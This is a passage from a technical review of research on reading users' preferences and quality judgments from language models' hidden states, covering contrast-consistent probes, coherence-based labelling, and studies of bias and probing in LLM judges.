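loss = min( max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m) ),

where m is a margin by which the scores should differ. With m = 0.2 and scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the two terms are 0.5 and 0, so the loss is 0. With scores of 0.50 and 0.45, they are 0.25 and 0.15, and the loss is 0.15. Training pushes the items apart without any information about which should be higher, and the probe has to find a direction that works for all the pairs at once. A variant that compares three items at a time worked best on average.

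The six datasets ranged from countries ordered by size to product reviews ordered by how favourable they are. In two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, the probes ranked items better than prompting did. In MPT-7B, a much larger model, the difference was small, which suggests that the probes did better partly because small models respond badly to ranking prompts.

Stoehr and colleagues count a ranking and its exact reverse as the same answer, because their loss is the same for both. A probe could therefore get a perfect score even if it ranked the gift the user would like least first.

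### Reading preferences between texts

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied contrast pairs to models used as judges. They showed a model two texts, asked a question such as which summary is more coherent, and completed the answer with "Choice 1" in one copy and "Choice 2" in the other. After normalising the hidden states as above, they subtracted one copy's states from the other's for each comparison. As the probe, they used the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. This method uses no consistency loss. It assumes that, once normalisation has removed the effect of the final token, the largest remaining difference between the copies is that one answer is right and the other wrong.

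The experiments covered models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, with between 0.5 and 123 billion parameters. Three of the six datasets contain human ratings of news summaries or short stories, and three test common sense. The baseline was to prompt each model for its choice, with the two texts in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The probe agreed with the human labels better than prompting did in every case except the smallest Qwen model. Probes trained on 5,000 labelled comparisons did better still, especially on the ratings of summaries and stories.

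The order reversed when they tested the probes on a new dataset. The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3.1 70B. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Each row shows the range over five probes, each trained on one of the other datasets.

| Tested on | Judgment | Trained with labels elsewhere | Trained without labels elsewhere |
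|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | Quality of a news summary | 0.63–0.78 | 0.77 |
| SummEval | Quality of a news summary | 0.58–0.77 | 0.76 |
| HANNA | Quality of a story | 0.59–0.71 | 0.70–0.71 |
| ROCStories | More fitting story ending | 0.71–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| MCTACO | More sensible answer about time | 0.67–0.96 | 0.95 |
| CaTeRS | Which event came first | 0.62–0.77 | 0.78 |

The choice of training data made almost no difference for the probes trained without labels. Most of them pointed in similar directions, ignoring sign, while the directions of the labelled probes were largely unrelated. This is good evidence of uniformity, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief. But a direction that works equally well for judging the quality of a story and the order of two events is unlikely to encode anything specific to preferences. It more likely encodes whether the answer just given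 fits the question.

That would make the probe an internal counterpart of the validator prompts in the previous section, since it reads the hidden state after the answer is already in the text. Maiya and colleagues consider this possibility because removing the probe's direction barely changed the models' choices. They removed it from the last token's hidden state at every layer, then asked five models for their choices as usual. The F1 scores changed by between −0.01 and 0.03. These models did not need that direction to choose, even though the preference can be decoded from it. Other directions may carry the same information.

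Maiya and colleagues also used LLMBar, a collection of paired replies to instructions. They trained probes on its ordinary subsets and tested them on the adversarial ones, which contain replies written to mislead a judge into choosing the one that follows the instruction less well. With Llama 3.1 70B, prompting and probes both did worse on the adversarial subsets, but the probes' performance fell less on all but one. Smaller models generally showed the same pattern. Misleading replies affected the internal signal less than the models' stated judgments here, although the test varied the replies and not the wording of the request.

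Raters labeled these datasets, not the people who made the requests. On MT-Bench, a set of chat replies, the majority vote of a panel counted as the right answer, and the probes reached an F1 score of about 0.8. If a user disagreed with the panel, a probe that matched the user's judgment would be marked wrong.

Maiya and colleagues admit that persona prompts, such as one describing the model as a smart professor, can change a probe's performance considerably. They call this a fundamental limitation of probing.

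### Any yes-or-no feature can pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, challenge the premise that few features obey the consistency rule. They prove that every binary feature of the questions can. Let h(q) be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. Consider a probe that returns

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is 0. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is 0 too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss whatever h is, and its final answer is h(q) itself.

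The consequence for wishes is easy to see with four invented questions about travellers.

| Question | Do most travellers want this? | Does this traveller want this? | Does the message mention a gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a traveller who is late want the quickest route? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does a traveller with a bad knee want the quickest route? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does a traveller who is late want a long walk? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
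| Does a traveller stiff from a long flight want a long walk? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three columns give different answers, and a probe that followed any of them would be perfectly consistent and confident.

The theorem does not show that training will find such a probe, or that the probe can be linear. To follow the last column, the probe has to favour "Yes" when the message mentions a gate and "No" when it doesn't. A linear probe can do this only if the hidden state encodes the combination of the gate and the final word. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They argue that the loss gives no reason to expect the probe to track truth, so the outcome depends on which feature is most prominent in the hidden states.

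They tested this by adding distractions to film reviews. In one experiment, with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, they randomly ended half the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Methods that had accurately identified the sentiment of the reviews were now right only 50 percent of the time, which is chance. Many of the probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. The sentiment was still in the hidden states, since a probe trained with labels could recover it.

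The next experiment used a more realistic distraction, a person's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her refusing to classify anything as a company because she dislikes capitalism. When the text was about a company, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

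Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may not represent Alice's view at all. It might only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt. A probe that followed her view would be useful for finding users' wishes, because Alice could be the user, but one that only matches words would fail on a user who writes "I suppose the shuttle is quickest, but my knee is killing me."

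The effects also depended on the model. T5-FLAN-XXL, which was trained to follow instructions, was fairly resistant to the random words, and its probes picked up Alice's opinion only after several repetitions.

Two further results weaken the original claims. First, contrast-consistent search and the principal-component method agreed more than their accuracies would predict, although only contrast-consistent search uses consistency. Burns and colleagues had also found similar accuracies for the two, 71.2 percent for contrast-consistent search and 70.1 percent for the principal component. Most of the success therefore seems to come from building contrast pairs rather than from requiring consistency. Second, on questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe's accuracy on Chinchilla changed with the instructions at the start of the prompt, such as an instruction to read the question literally.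 This makes it less likely that the probe detects knowledge that is unaffected by wording.

Stoehr and colleagues reply that the criticism applies less to their ranking method, because they mainly want good predictions and test them on unseen rankings. This supports using the method on those tasks, but it doesn't show which feature the probe would find on other tasks.

### Removing the distraction

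*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partial fix, based on an explanation of how a word like "Banana" can still affect the result after normalisation. The word appears in both copies of a contrast pair, but it may not cancel out, because the model may encode the combination of "Banana" and the final label separately from the word and the label. Suppose that h⁺ exceeds h⁻ by 6 in the "Banana" prompts and by 4 in the "Shed" prompts. Subtracting the overall average of 5 leaves +1 and −1, the same pattern that a right answer produced in the earlier example.

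Their method, cluster-norm, first averages the two hidden states within each pair. One copy in each pair is right and the other wrong, so the average should carry little information about the answer but still contains whatever the copies share. The method groups similar averages into clusters and normalises within each cluster. If the clusters match the two words, this subtracts 6 from the "Banana" differences and 4 from the "Shed" differences, which removes the distraction. Sentiment information remains because each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

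In Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53 to 77 percent when the prompts contained random words, and from 56 to 77 percent when they contained Alice's opinion. The principal-component method's accuracy rose from 51 to 81 percent with random words, but only from 68 to 69 percent with Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion interfered less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they could not reproduce the result about her dislike of companies in any of the three models they tried.

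Cluster-norm does not make contrast-consistent search less sensitive to the persona in the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, contrast-consistent search was right 66 percent of the time with a plain prompt and 76 percent when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful professor. The figures with cluster-norm were 65 and 76 percent. A probe trained with labels reached 81 percent under both prompts, so the information was equally available each time, and only the accuracy of the methods without labels depended on the persona.

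When the statements are about users' wishes, normalising within clusters could remove the difference a researcher is looking for. Suppose half the travellers in a dataset mention a bad knee and the other half a departing flight, and each pair contains one statement that the traveller wants the quickest route and one that they don't. Both statements also describe the traveller's situation, so the clusters could easily separate the two groups. The right answer would then be the same for everyone in a cluster. If h⁺ − h⁻ is 6 for every traveller with a flight to catch and 4 for every traveller with a bad knee, normalising within clusters leaves 0 for everyone. This is the same calculation as for "Banana" and "Shed", and nothing in it distinguishes noise from a difference in what users want.

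### Labels that predict each other

If consistency between two opposite statements is too weak, a stronger requirement might work better. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for labels that fit together across a whole dataset. Their method, internal coherence maximization, uses output probabilities and not hidden states. It searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

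U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures mutual predictability. The model assigns a probability to each example's label, given all the other examples and their labels, and P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as rating reply A above reply B and also B above A. The constant α sets the balance between the two and usually starts at 50.

Suppose four examples have labels that don't contradict each other. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, P(D) is 4 × log 0.9, or about −0.42, and the score is −21. If it gives each label a probability of 0.6, the score is −102. The labels score higher when the model can recognise one concept behind them. Penalising contradictions prevents a trivial solution in which every example gets the same label.

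Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a poor start.

The most relevant test used Alpaca, a dataset in which people choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. When Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on the labels from their search, it agreed with the majority verdict of four people 68.0 percent of the time. Training on human labels, each from a single annotator, gave 65.5 percent, and contrast-consistent search gave 53.0 percent. Their method is therefore a good way to find out what people usually prefer.

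They also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. Anthropic's reward model, a separate model that scores replies, rated its replies about as highly on average as those of a version trained with human labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied the search to benchmarks of moral judgment, where it outperformed untuned models and chatbots. Those benchmarks also concern norms that many people share.

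Wen and colleagues then built a task around an imagined reader who likes poems about the sun. They had a model write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", the one the reader would always prefer. The instructions asked only which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing.

The task was designed to be impossible, since the model had no indication that the sun mattered. The result shows that coherence cannot supply the missing information, but it doesn't show that the method would miss a preference the user has revealed. Labels based on the word "sun" would contain no contradictions, and a model that inferred the rule could predict each label from the others. The search missed them because it converges on a concept that already comes easily to the model, which for poems is a general idea of quality.

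Coherence may explain little of even the Alpaca result. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that a single example with a random label brought the same model within one point of its accuracy with several correctly labelled examples. A random label contains no information about anyone's preferences, so the example probably helps by indicating the kind of task, which the model can then do using what it has already learned about helpful replies.

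Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original method. Although Wen and colleagues confirmed the settings, the accuracy of the labels in the Alpaca run rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the search had finished with 256 examples. A researcher who had no correct labels to compare against would not know when to stop the search.

### Stress tests with competing concepts

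Most of this work uses unusually convenient datasets, in which yes and no answers are about equally common, every question has a definite answer, and nothing in the text is more prominent than the concept of interest. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed each of these three properties in turn. They tested contrast-consistent search, the principal-component method, several ways of prompting, and probes trained on easy labelled examples. None of these methods was reliable when any one of the properties was missing.

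Their test of prominence comes closest to the problem of wishes. It uses statements by politicians and other public figures that vary independently in factual accuracy and political leaning. One prompt has the model classify them by accuracy, and another by leaning. Most methods did well with the leaning prompt and badly with the accuracy prompt, because they picked up political leaning in both cases. The same thing happened with comments from a news site, where the methods picked up toxicity rather than other kinds of incivility.

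These methods are therefore unstable even if rewording does not change their classifications, because their judgment stays the same when the request changes. This failure affected both methods that use the model's outputs and those that use its hidden states, so reading the hidden states does not avoid it.

The other two conditions are also common among users. Canavan and colleagues varied the balance of the training data, in one case using computer commands that were 99 percent safe ones. Users' requests are often lopsided too. Most people who ask for directions want the quickest route, and the traveller with a bad knee is a rare exception. Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical problems with political value judgments, for which a good method should return a probability near 0.5. The same difficulty arises when a user hasn't decided between two gifts, because a probe trained to be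 confident will tend to report a preference the user doesn't have yet.

They tried two remedies. One combined several predictors trained without labels, in the hope that at least one had found the right concept. The other added labels from an easier task to rule out the wrong concepts. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably.

### This user's wish and the usual one

Consistency cannot distinguish what this user wants from what people usually want, since both reach the lowest possible loss in the table of travellers. When the two differ, a method without labels will follow whichever is more prominent in the model. The experiments suggest that the general concept is often more prominent, unless the prompt contains something more conspicuous, such as Alice's opinion.

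Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency rules to have the same problem. A model that predicts text from many people benefits from representing many points of view, each of which can be as coherent as the model's own. This also applies to wishes, because a model can coherently represent what most travellers want, what a cautious traveller wants and what this traveller wants.

Stability also requires the judgment to change with the user's intent, which would separate them. To impose this requirement, a researcher has to know which pairs of requests differ in intent, and that knowledge is a kind of label. The labelled probes in these studies found the sentiment of a review despite the distractions of Alice's opinion and the word "Banana", so labels can help find a concept that a stronger one hides. None of the experiments described here tested whether labels could recover a user's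 particular wish.

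## Reading human preferences from inside model judges

Labels helped the probes in those experiments because they specified which concept to look for. Mukherjee and Sitaram used labels on a much larger scale to study model judges. They assembled 64 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 0.36 to 405 billion parameters, and had 50 of them choose between paired replies. People had already marked the better reply in each pair. Mukherjee and Sitaram wanted to know whether a judge's hidden states contain the information needed to choose the right reply even when the judge chooses the wrong one.

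### Fifty judges on misleading pairs

The main test uses the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse reply is often longer or more polished. Judges also tend to favour a reply because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge gives reply A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the average probability for A is 0.65.

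The averaged verdicts matched the human label on 45.6 percent of the pairs, which is worse than guessing. Without averaging, they matched on 48.3 percent. Averaging lowered agreement because the judges preferred longer replies, and position bias had partly hidden this preference by making some verdicts depend on the order of the replies rather than their content. The same judges reached a median of 89 percent on LLMBar's easy pairs.

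Mukherjee and Sitaram trained two kinds of probe and tested each on pairs it had not seen. The lens probe takes the hidden state after every layer, at the point where the judge is about to give its verdict, and applies the model's own output layer to it, as if the computation had stopped there. This gives one number per layer for how strongly the judge favours reply A, and a small classifier learns how to weight the layers. For a model with 40 layers, the classifier has only 41 adjustable numbers. The other probe, which I call the direct probe, compresses the hidden states themselves to 48 numbers and classifies those.

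The lens probe was right on 75.8 percent of the pairs and the direct probe on 84.6 percent. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same results.

Always picking the shorter reply, which requires no language model, is right 79.9 percent of the time on this benchmark. That is more accurate than every verdict average and the lens probe. Both probes could simply be measuring length.

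### Taking length out of the probe

To test this, the researchers measured nine surface features, including length, position, lists, headers and bold text, and used a regression to predict each of the probe's inputs from them. They subtracted each prediction from the actual input and trained the probe on the remainder. For example, if an input is 5.0 for one pair and the regression predicts 4.2 from the difference in length and formatting, the probe gets 0.8.

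Removing the surface features lowered the lens probe's accuracy to 61.0 percent and the direct probe's to 68.6 percent. The same probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50.0 and 50.7 percent, so the procedure alone does not explain the accuracy. For all 50 judges, training on the real labels gave higher accuracy than training on shuffled ones.

A separate control kept the inputs unchanged but used a subset of pairs balanced so that length no longer predicted the label. On this subset, the probe scored 68.4 percent and the averaged verdicts scored 48.2 percent. I find this the more informative comparison because the probe and the verdicts are scored on the same pairs, and length can neither help nor mislead either one. The gap is about 20 points, roughly half the original 39-point gap between the direct probe and the verdicts.

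The 48.2 percent is surprising. If these judges' only flaw were a preference for long replies, they should do well on pairs where length doesn't indicate which reply is better, but they do no better than chance.

Both controls are imperfect. Unmeasured surface features, such as a confident tone, may predict the label even in a set designed to be deceptive. The regression also removes some information about quality, because good replies in LLMBar are mostly short, so anything in the hidden states that tracks quality will also correlate with length. The 68.6 percent could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what the hidden states contain about quality.

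### Eight benchmarks and the surface-confound score

The researchers repeated the comparison on seven other sets of paired replies. For each set, they also trained a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two replies. They call its accuracy on unseen pairs the surface-confound score. The score requires some labelled pairs but no access to the judge's hidden states, so an evaluator can compute it before deciding whether to train a probe.

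The table gives the average percentage of correct choices for the 50 judges.

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict | Verdict averaged over orders | Lens probe | Direct probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
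| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |
| Mean | 66 | 57.7 | 62.5 | 69.4 | 72.1 |

The lens probe beats the plain verdict on all eight benchmarks, by 11.7 points on average. Judges built from the same base model are not independent, so the researchers also treated each of the 21 model families as one unit. The average gain was then 10.8 points, and HH-RLHF was the only benchmark where the uncertainty range included zero.

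The gain follows the surface-confound score closely. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings through the differences in rank, d:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The eight benchmarks rank in nearly the same order by surface-confound score as by the lens probe's gain over the plain verdict (Spearman's ρ ≈ 0.90). Between the two rankings, four benchmarks move by one place, PKU-SafeRLHF moves by two, and the other three don't move, so the squared differences sum to 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/504. Dropping any one benchmark leaves the correlation between 0.86 and 0.96, and adjusting for the judges' overall accuracy doesn't change it. Scores from the first run also predicted the gains in the second, but both runs used the same eight benchmarks, so this is little evidence that the correlation holds for others.

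Mukherjee and Sitaram interpret the correlation as showing that judges are easily misled into wrong outputs when a surface feature strongly predicts the label, so their hidden states are worth reading in those cases. But the same correlation would appear if the probes had learned to use length. A probe can detect length in the hidden states, and length helps most where it best predicts the label.

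On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predict the labels 98 percent of the time. After the researchers removed them, the probe beat its shuffled-label control by 8.6 points. If that control was near 50 percent, as on LLMBar, the probe was right roughly 59 percent of the time, less often than the judges' own verdicts. Much of the 22-point gain on RewardBench 2 could then come from length.

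The probes also depend on the benchmark they were trained on. One trained on LLMBar lost 29 points when applied to RewardBench 2. If that loss is measured from the verdicts' 62 percent, the probe scored about 33 percent, so it may have learned a cue that points the other way in the new pairs. When the researchers trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth, a simple probe beat the verdict in only one of eight cases. A version that pooled the datasets more carefully gained 3 points. Mukherjee and Sitaram object that a length rule would make a poor judge because it needs labels from the benchmark it scores and fails on others, but this is largely true of their probes as well.

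### Where the hidden states add nothing

Averaging over both orders requires no labels and raises mean accuracy by 5 points. The lens probe is less accurate than these averaged verdicts on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, and only slightly more accurate on Chatbot Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of its advantage comes from the two benchmarks at the top of the table.

The researchers also predicted that the advantage would vanish when a judge scores a single reply against a rubric, because the judge has no second reply to favor for its length or position. They tested this on 80 human ratings from each of two benchmarks in Indian languages. On one, the correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judges' stated scores and 0.017 for the probe. On the other, the correlations were 0.013 and −0.053, respectively.

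The prediction held, but the judges' stated scores were unrelated to the human ratings, and using their hidden states instead did not help. Either the judges lacked the relevant information, or 80 ratings were too few to detect it.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect the first. It compared 42 judges with human raters, also on Indic benchmarks. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as the humans did, but their agreement with the humans was only 58 to 66 percent as high. The judges evidently share a standard that differs from the raters'. If their hidden states mainly encode that standard, a probe can recover little about human preferences.

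### Editing the judge while it runs

Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 of the judges to find out what produces the verdicts. In one experiment, they ran a judge on a pair of replies, ran it again with the replies swapped, and copied the hidden state from the second run into the first. In the median judge, the copied state first flipped most verdicts at 58 percent of the network's depth. Applying the output layer to intermediate states recovered the final verdict only at about 91 percent. The information that determines the verdict is therefore present in the middle layers, well before the output layer can decode it. The depths are approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths, with 8 to 12 pairs for each judge.

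The depth at which a judge's verdict could first be flipped had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much its probe gained. This suggests that how a judge settles on its verdict is separate from how much human preference a probe can recover from it.

Position bias depended partly on a small number of attention heads, the parallel units that make up a model's attention mechanism. Switching off the most important heads reduced the bias by 33 to 54 percent, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3 percent. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51 percent.

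For length bias, the researchers found a direction û in the hidden states that predicts length, scaled it to length 1, and removed it:

h′ = h − (h·û)û.

If h = (3, 1) and û = (0.6, 0.8), then h·û is 2.6, and subtracting 2.6û from h gives h′ = (1.44, −1.08). h′ has no component along û, and the part of h at a right angle to û is unchanged. Removing components from hidden states in this way moved the measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter replies. Pushing hidden states along the bias directions, rather than removing those components, flipped about 67 percent of verdicts.

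Removing length bias did not change the judges' agreement with the human labels. If the judges had formed the right judgment and length bias had overridden it, removing the bias should have increased agreement. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that a probe is needed to recover the preference. It is just as reasonable to conclude that the judges' verdicts weren't based on that preference, which would also explain why the judges did no better than chance on the pairs balanced for length.

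### Whether the labels do the work

The most serious objection to the comparison is that the probe learns from human labels on the same benchmark, while the judge gets only an instruction. If a simple pattern in the benchmark predicts the labels, a few labelled pairs are enough for the probe to learn it. The gap between the probe and the judge might then show what a classifier can learn from hidden states rather than what the model judges.

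Labels can help even when they add no new information about the replies. Reversing all the verdicts of a judge that is right on 45.6 percent of pairs would raise its accuracy to 54.4 percent, and a classifier trained on labels will learn to do this.

A fair test gives the labels to the output as well. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in each of several experiments that do this.

| Experiment | Verdict without labels | Output trained on labels | Probe trained on labels |
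|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, final layer against all layers | 45.4 | 58.2 | 73.8 |
| RewardBench 2, final layer against all layers | 67.8 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Four judges on three benchmarks, 256 labels | 55.0 | 72.4 | 63.4 |
| One 24-billion-parameter judge, 3,349 labels | 70.0 | 65.9 | 75.3 |

In the top two rows, a classifier receives the labels but only the final layer's number. On LLMBar, labels alone account for about 13 of the 28 points between the verdict and the probe, and the earlier layers add the other 16 (figures are rounded). On RewardBench 2, labels account for 3 points and the earlier layers add 12. The objection therefore explains only part of the gap. These rows do not control for length, so some of what the earlier layers add may be information about length.

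The third row compares the lens probe with LoRA, a method that retrains a judge by adding a small set of adjustable weights. With the same 256 labels, the retrained judges scored 9 points higher than the probe. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the probe scored 59.2 percent, below the untrained verdict's 66.7, while LoRA scored 75.3.

The last row shows that retraining every weight of the judge made it worse. Most of the drop was on PKU-SafeRLHF. Without that benchmark, the retrained judge rose from 69.0 to 71.5 percent, compared with 78.1 percent for the probe. The researchers used default settings and do not claim that a probe would beat a well-tuned judge.

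They also compare the probe with two simpler fixes at equal label budgets: taking the majority of five sampled verdicts, and telling the judge to ignore length and position. With 256 labels, the probe averaged 68.2 percent, against 58.1 for the majority vote and 61.7 for the instruction. But neither fix can learn from labels, so the budgets are equal only in name and this result doesn't answer the objection.

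*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) independently tests whether correcting a judge's hidden states works better than adjusting only its output probabilities when both methods are trained on the same human ratings. Because people often disagree, the goal was to match the whole spread of human ratings for each item. The distance between a judge's rating probabilities and the human ratings is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 0.83 when they don't overlap. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance over 14 benchmarks was 0.565. The best method that adjusts only the output probabilities reduced it to 0.377, compared with 0.352 for a learned correction to the hidden states.

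Adjusting the output thus achieved 88 percent of the improvement. The hidden-state correction did better on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, so the hidden states do seem to contain additional information, but it accounts for only a small share of the improvement from labels. The output adjustment presumably learns, in part, how generous the raters are overall, which is not information about any particular reply.

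Mukherjee and Sitaram respond to the objection by claiming only that the signal can be decoded and has causal influence, not that a judge used what the probe reads. They add that the signal is useful either way. To show this, they trained a small model on labelled pairs of replies from LLMBar and tested it on 80 unseen pairs. It chose correctly 46.3 percent of the time when trained on the judge's verdicts, 78.7 percent when trained on the probe's labels, and 82.5 percent when trained on human labels.

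This is a good argument for using the probe as a tool, but it doesn't show whether the model has a steadier judgment than the one it states. A probe that has learned a regularity in the benchmark would be just as useful for labelling more of the same benchmark.

### Transfer to a judge the probe has not seen

If judges share an internal representation of quality, a probe trained on some of them should work on another. The researchers trained a probe on 49 judges and applied it to the fiftieth without any labels for that judge. On LLMBar, the probe was more accurate than the new judge's verdicts by 7.7 points on average, and it improved accuracy for 78 percent of judges. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on JudgeBench and by 3.1 on RewardBench 2.

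A gain of 7.7 points takes the average judge to between 53 and 56 percent, depending on which verdict one starts from, far below the 75.8 percent of a lens probe trained on the judge itself. The researchers call the transfer zero-label, but the probe had still learned from human labels on the same benchmark, because those labels describe pairs of replies, not judges. Adding length to the probe's inputs raised the gain on LLMBar to 32.2 points, but the researchers disregard that figure because length almost gives away the answers there.

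Supervision cannot explain every gain from hidden states, because the probes that Maiya and colleagues trained without labels beat prompting in almost every case. Some studies of judges that score one reply at a time suggest the same.

### Scoring one reply at a time

A model asked to rate the same reply from 1 to 10 several times often gives different ratings. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 model judges rate the same replies ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time, and some gave it only 40 to 50 percent. The ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. On a 5-point scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred reply higher in 50.1 percent of pairs and at least as high in 92.6 percent, so it gave both replies the same rating in over 40 percent of pairs.

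One remedy is to use all the probabilities the model assigns to the possible ratings:

weighted rating = Σ i · P(i).

Suppose a judge's most likely rating for each of two replies is 7, with a probability of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is on 8 for the first reply and on 5 for the second. Weighting each rating by its probability gives averages of 7.4 and 6.2, which breaks the tie and removes the randomness of sampling.

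Girrbach and colleagues compared this with the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the reply is good, and with probes on the hidden state at the point where the rating would appear. They call all three methods latent, although the first two use output probabilities and only the probes use hidden states. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten sets of paired replies, then the average correlation with reference ratings from people or GPT-4.

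| Judge | Measure | 10-point rating | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Pairs correct (%) | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Phi-4 | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | Pairs correct (%) | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Qwen3 14B | Correlation | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus 7B | Pairs correct (%) | 66 | unusable | 7 | 73 |
| Prometheus 7B | Correlation | 0.36 | unusable | 0.03 | 0.40 |

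In Phi-4, weighting ratings by their output probabilities works as well as the probe on pairs, so there is no sign that the hidden states contain a judgment missing from the output. In Qwen3 14B, the weighted rating fails, but the probability of "yes" matches the probe. The probe is clearly better only for Prometheus, whose training as a judge left it unable to follow the other prompts. Much of the apparent gap between output and hidden states is therefore a gap between sampled ratings and output probabilities.

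The probes in this table learned from preference pairs that GPT-4 had labelled. Girrbach and colleagues also trained probes without preference labels, using replies from strong models as good examples and replies from weak models as bad ones. The two kinds of probe had almost the same average accuracy on pairs. This weakens the supervision objection, although the probes trained without labels may partly detect the style of strong models.

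One JudgeBench result conflicts with the eight-benchmark table. Girrbach and colleagues report 88 to 90 percent for their Phi-4 and Qwen3 probes, while Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes reached about 55 percent. The two studies used different judges, training data and formats, but the gap is very large for those differences to explain. Until someone resolves the conflict, JudgeBench is a weak example of a benchmark where hidden states add nothing.

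*Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a comparison with no labels on either side. Like the lens probe, its method applies the output layer to the hidden state after every layer. It then averages the scores for each possible rating across layers, converts the averages to probabilities and uses these to compute a weighted rating. The untuned version weights all layers equally, so it requires no training on human labels.

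In an invented example, the final layer's raw scores for the ratings 3, 4 and 5 are 0, 1 and 3, which give a weighted rating of 4.80. An earlier layer favors the lower ratings, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Averaging the two layers' scores gives 1, 1 and 1.5, and the weighted rating falls to 4.18.

Across three benchmarks, the untuned method correlated better with human ratings than the final layer's weighted rating did in five of six models. The largest gains were in Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.495 to 0.569, and Mistral 7B, from 0.277 to 0.349. In two other models the gain was 0.01 or less, and in InternLM3 8B the correlation fell from 0.468 to 0.436. When the layers' weights were learned from a small set of human ratings, InternLM3 8B also improved on its final layer's rating, and the results for most of the other models changed little.

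When Lai and colleagues examined individual layers of two models, the correlation was highest around layers 20 to 30 and dropped at the end. They suggest that the last layer specialises in predicting the next token and loses some detail about quality. This is evidence for a better judgment inside the model, and the supervision objection doesn't apply to it. But the improvement is modest, and some of it may arise because averaging also spreads the ratings out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a related pattern in small models, whose hidden states carry information about quality even when the models write poorly.

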